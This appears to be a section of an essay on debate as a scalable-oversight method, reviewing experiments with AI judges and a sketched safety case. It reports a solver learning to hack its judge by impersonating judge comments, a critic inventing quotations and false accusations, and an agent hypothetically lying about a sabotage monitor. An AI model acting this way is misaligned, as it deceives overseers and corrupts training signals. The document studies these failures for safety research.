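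Where debate helped, the critic might give the judge a specific case it could work through, such as a grid on which a proposed rule failed or an input for which a program produced the wrong output. In the two pairings that did not benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent of the time with one.

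This is some evidence that judges should check a small step rather than go by which side sounds more credible. However, both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. Also, the puzzles were difficult because their rules were hard to find, and a judge shown the right rule needed no unfamiliar concept to check it.

Where debate helped, a second round, in which the debaters replied to each other, left the judge's verdict unchanged 94 to 99 per cent of the time. One round can be enough to expose a wrong program, because a single counterexample can refute it, but this result is weak evidence about disputes that take many rounds to narrow down. More computing power alone does not explain the benefit of debate, since consultancy with a second independent consultant still did worse on the programming problems.

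In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The paper considers this the more important error to reduce. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This reasoning holds if developers train only the proposer. If they also train the critic, rejecting a right answer rewards the critic for a bad objection, so both kinds of error teach a model something false.

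### Training both sides against a fixed judge

The researchers in that experiment collected verdicts but did not train anything on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a Google DeepMind team that included Shah, describes an experiment that used verdicts as rewards. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

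In the baseline condition, a player called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the main debate condition, a second player, Bob, criticised the solution before the judge ruled. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The same model played both parts and learned from both. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

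Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge. Her reward kept rising while her answers became less accurate. She used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained these impersonations, and by 60 per cent of the way through, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains that persuading an AI judge is often easier than solving the problem.

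With Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline. Training with the answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate. This matters more because developers will want to use debate where they have no answer key and cannot tell when to stop training.

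Bob did not become an honest critic, though. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply restored nearly all the accuracy the judge had lost, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

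These results depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. However, an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake, and the judge may need that explanation most when the concepts are unfamiliar. The paper also describes a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made the solver more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

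The honest side can also struggle to learn how to win. In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob could learn to recognise which solutions were correct, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suspect this was because the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. Debate assumes that a capable and truthful debater can convince the judge of what it knows, but Bob had trouble doing so.

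The experiment supports debate as a way of slowing judge hacking, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about a judge who cannot follow the argument, because the judge, Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. The judge also had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. Even if Bob found a faulty step, the answer might still be right, so checking that step might not be enough and the judge might have to solve the problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that weaker judges were generally fooled more thoroughly, but could not rule out that the gap in ability between judge and trained model also mattered.

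### What a safety case asks of its judges

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument has four parts: the agent has become good at debate, this skill means it is mostly honest, it will stay mostly honest while the company uses it, and the company can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

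We can expect a system trained to debate well to be mostly honest only under several conditions that nobody has yet secured. Training has to explore widely enough to find honest strategies, debaters need a way to deal with obfuscated arguments, and the human input has to be good. Judges don't have to be perfect, since the system is only expected to be mostly honest. But they have to be accurate on the strange questions that trained debaters may bring them, so testing them on ordinary questions before training would not be enough. A company would have to keep testing its judges on final subclaims from recent debates, with independent experts establishing the right answers.

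Scattered mistakes weaken the safety case much less than concentrated ones. Suppose the agent reports 10,000 results and 100 of them are false, so it is honest 99 per cent of the time. If the false results are spread over unrelated projects, each may waste a few days before another result contradicts it. But if all 100 concern a monitoring system that is supposed to detect sabotage, the company may come to trust a monitor that does not work.

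Buhl and colleagues also rely on online training, in which the company keeps training the agent during use. This can correct an agent that starts to drift towards dishonesty, provided judges recognise the dishonest answers. If the answers fall within a shared blind spot, further training reinforces them.

This argument is meant for low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions cannot do serious harm. The company has time to notice a bad pattern and correct it, so average honesty is a reasonable standard. In a high-stakes setting, a single wrong answer can be disastrous. For example, an agent might be asked whether its successor is safe to connect to the company's security systems, and later training would not undo the damage from a false answer. If a company made 100 such decisions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one would be about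 63 per cent. An agent that knew which questions were most important could also lie about those and be honest about everything else.

High-stakes uses therefore need a limit on the chance of error in each decision, not just a good average record in debate training. They also need safeguards that still work if the verdict is wrong. For example, the company could keep the successor disconnected until people had tested it in other ways.

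### Choosing questions, abstaining and recording probabilities

If judges must understand the concepts in dispute, developers should train only on questions whose concepts the judges know or can learn in the time available. Before counting a verdict, developers could test the judge's understanding by asking what would follow if a particular objection were true. This rule would exclude many of the questions people most want help with. Developers would have to hope that a model trained to be honest about subjects familiar to the judges would also be honest about unfamiliar ones.

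If judging which side is more plausible is enough for a verdict, developers can use harder questions, but they need evidence that an opponent finds the flaws and that judges recognise them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes an audit before use to measure whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The audit needs questions with known answers. Developers would also have reason to avoid subjects on which most judges share a strong and possibly mistaken belief.

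If the judge checks only one step, the question has to break down into steps that people judge reliably, and the argument has to be stable, meaning that a few small errors cannot overturn it. Developers should then choose questions based on the final subclaims their debates reach. A physics question might be suitable if its debates end in arithmetic, while a question about everyday life might be unsuitable if its debates end in claims about rare events.

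Abstention is safest when the verdict leads to a single decision. A judge who does not understand the dispute can say so, and the developer can wait or ask someone else. In training, abstention can reward a debater for confusing the judge. Suppose a dishonest debater would win only 20 per cent of its debates if the judge understood them, and an abstention gives each side half the reward. The debater can then raise its average reward from 0.2 to 0.5 by making every debate incomprehensible. Counting an abstention against the side that proposed the answer gives the critic the same incentive. If the developer leaves the debate out of training, a dishonest debater who was about to lose still avoids the penalty. In the Google DeepMind experiments, early versions of debate that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

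A developer who believes that judges need to understand the dispute will still want to let them abstain, and must either accept this drawback or make the debaters responsible for being clear. One option is to give the judge more time and further explanations before allowing an abstention. Abstention should be rarer under the step-checking view, because a judge who cannot decide the final subclaim can ask the debaters to split it again.

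Probabilities suit the comparative view best. If a judge must pick a winner, a trick that moves their confidence in one debater from 49 to 51 per cent changes who receives the whole reward. If the judge's probability sets the reward, the same trick changes it by only 0.02. This weakens the incentive for slight manipulation, but it does not help when a debater can make the judge confidently wrong. Repeated votes are a poor substitute for a considered probability. The eight votes in the Google DeepMind experiment measured the judge's consistency, and a judge with a blind spot can be wrong all eight times.

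Those who think understanding is necessary would want each verdict to include a score for how well the judge followed the dispute, alongside the probability. A judge might write 60 per cent because the evidence was mixed or because the argument was too hard to follow, and only the second is a reason to find another judge. Developers who use step-checking should record the probability of the final subclaim separately from that of the whole answer, since the two can differ widely, as they did in the flawed 100-step argument.
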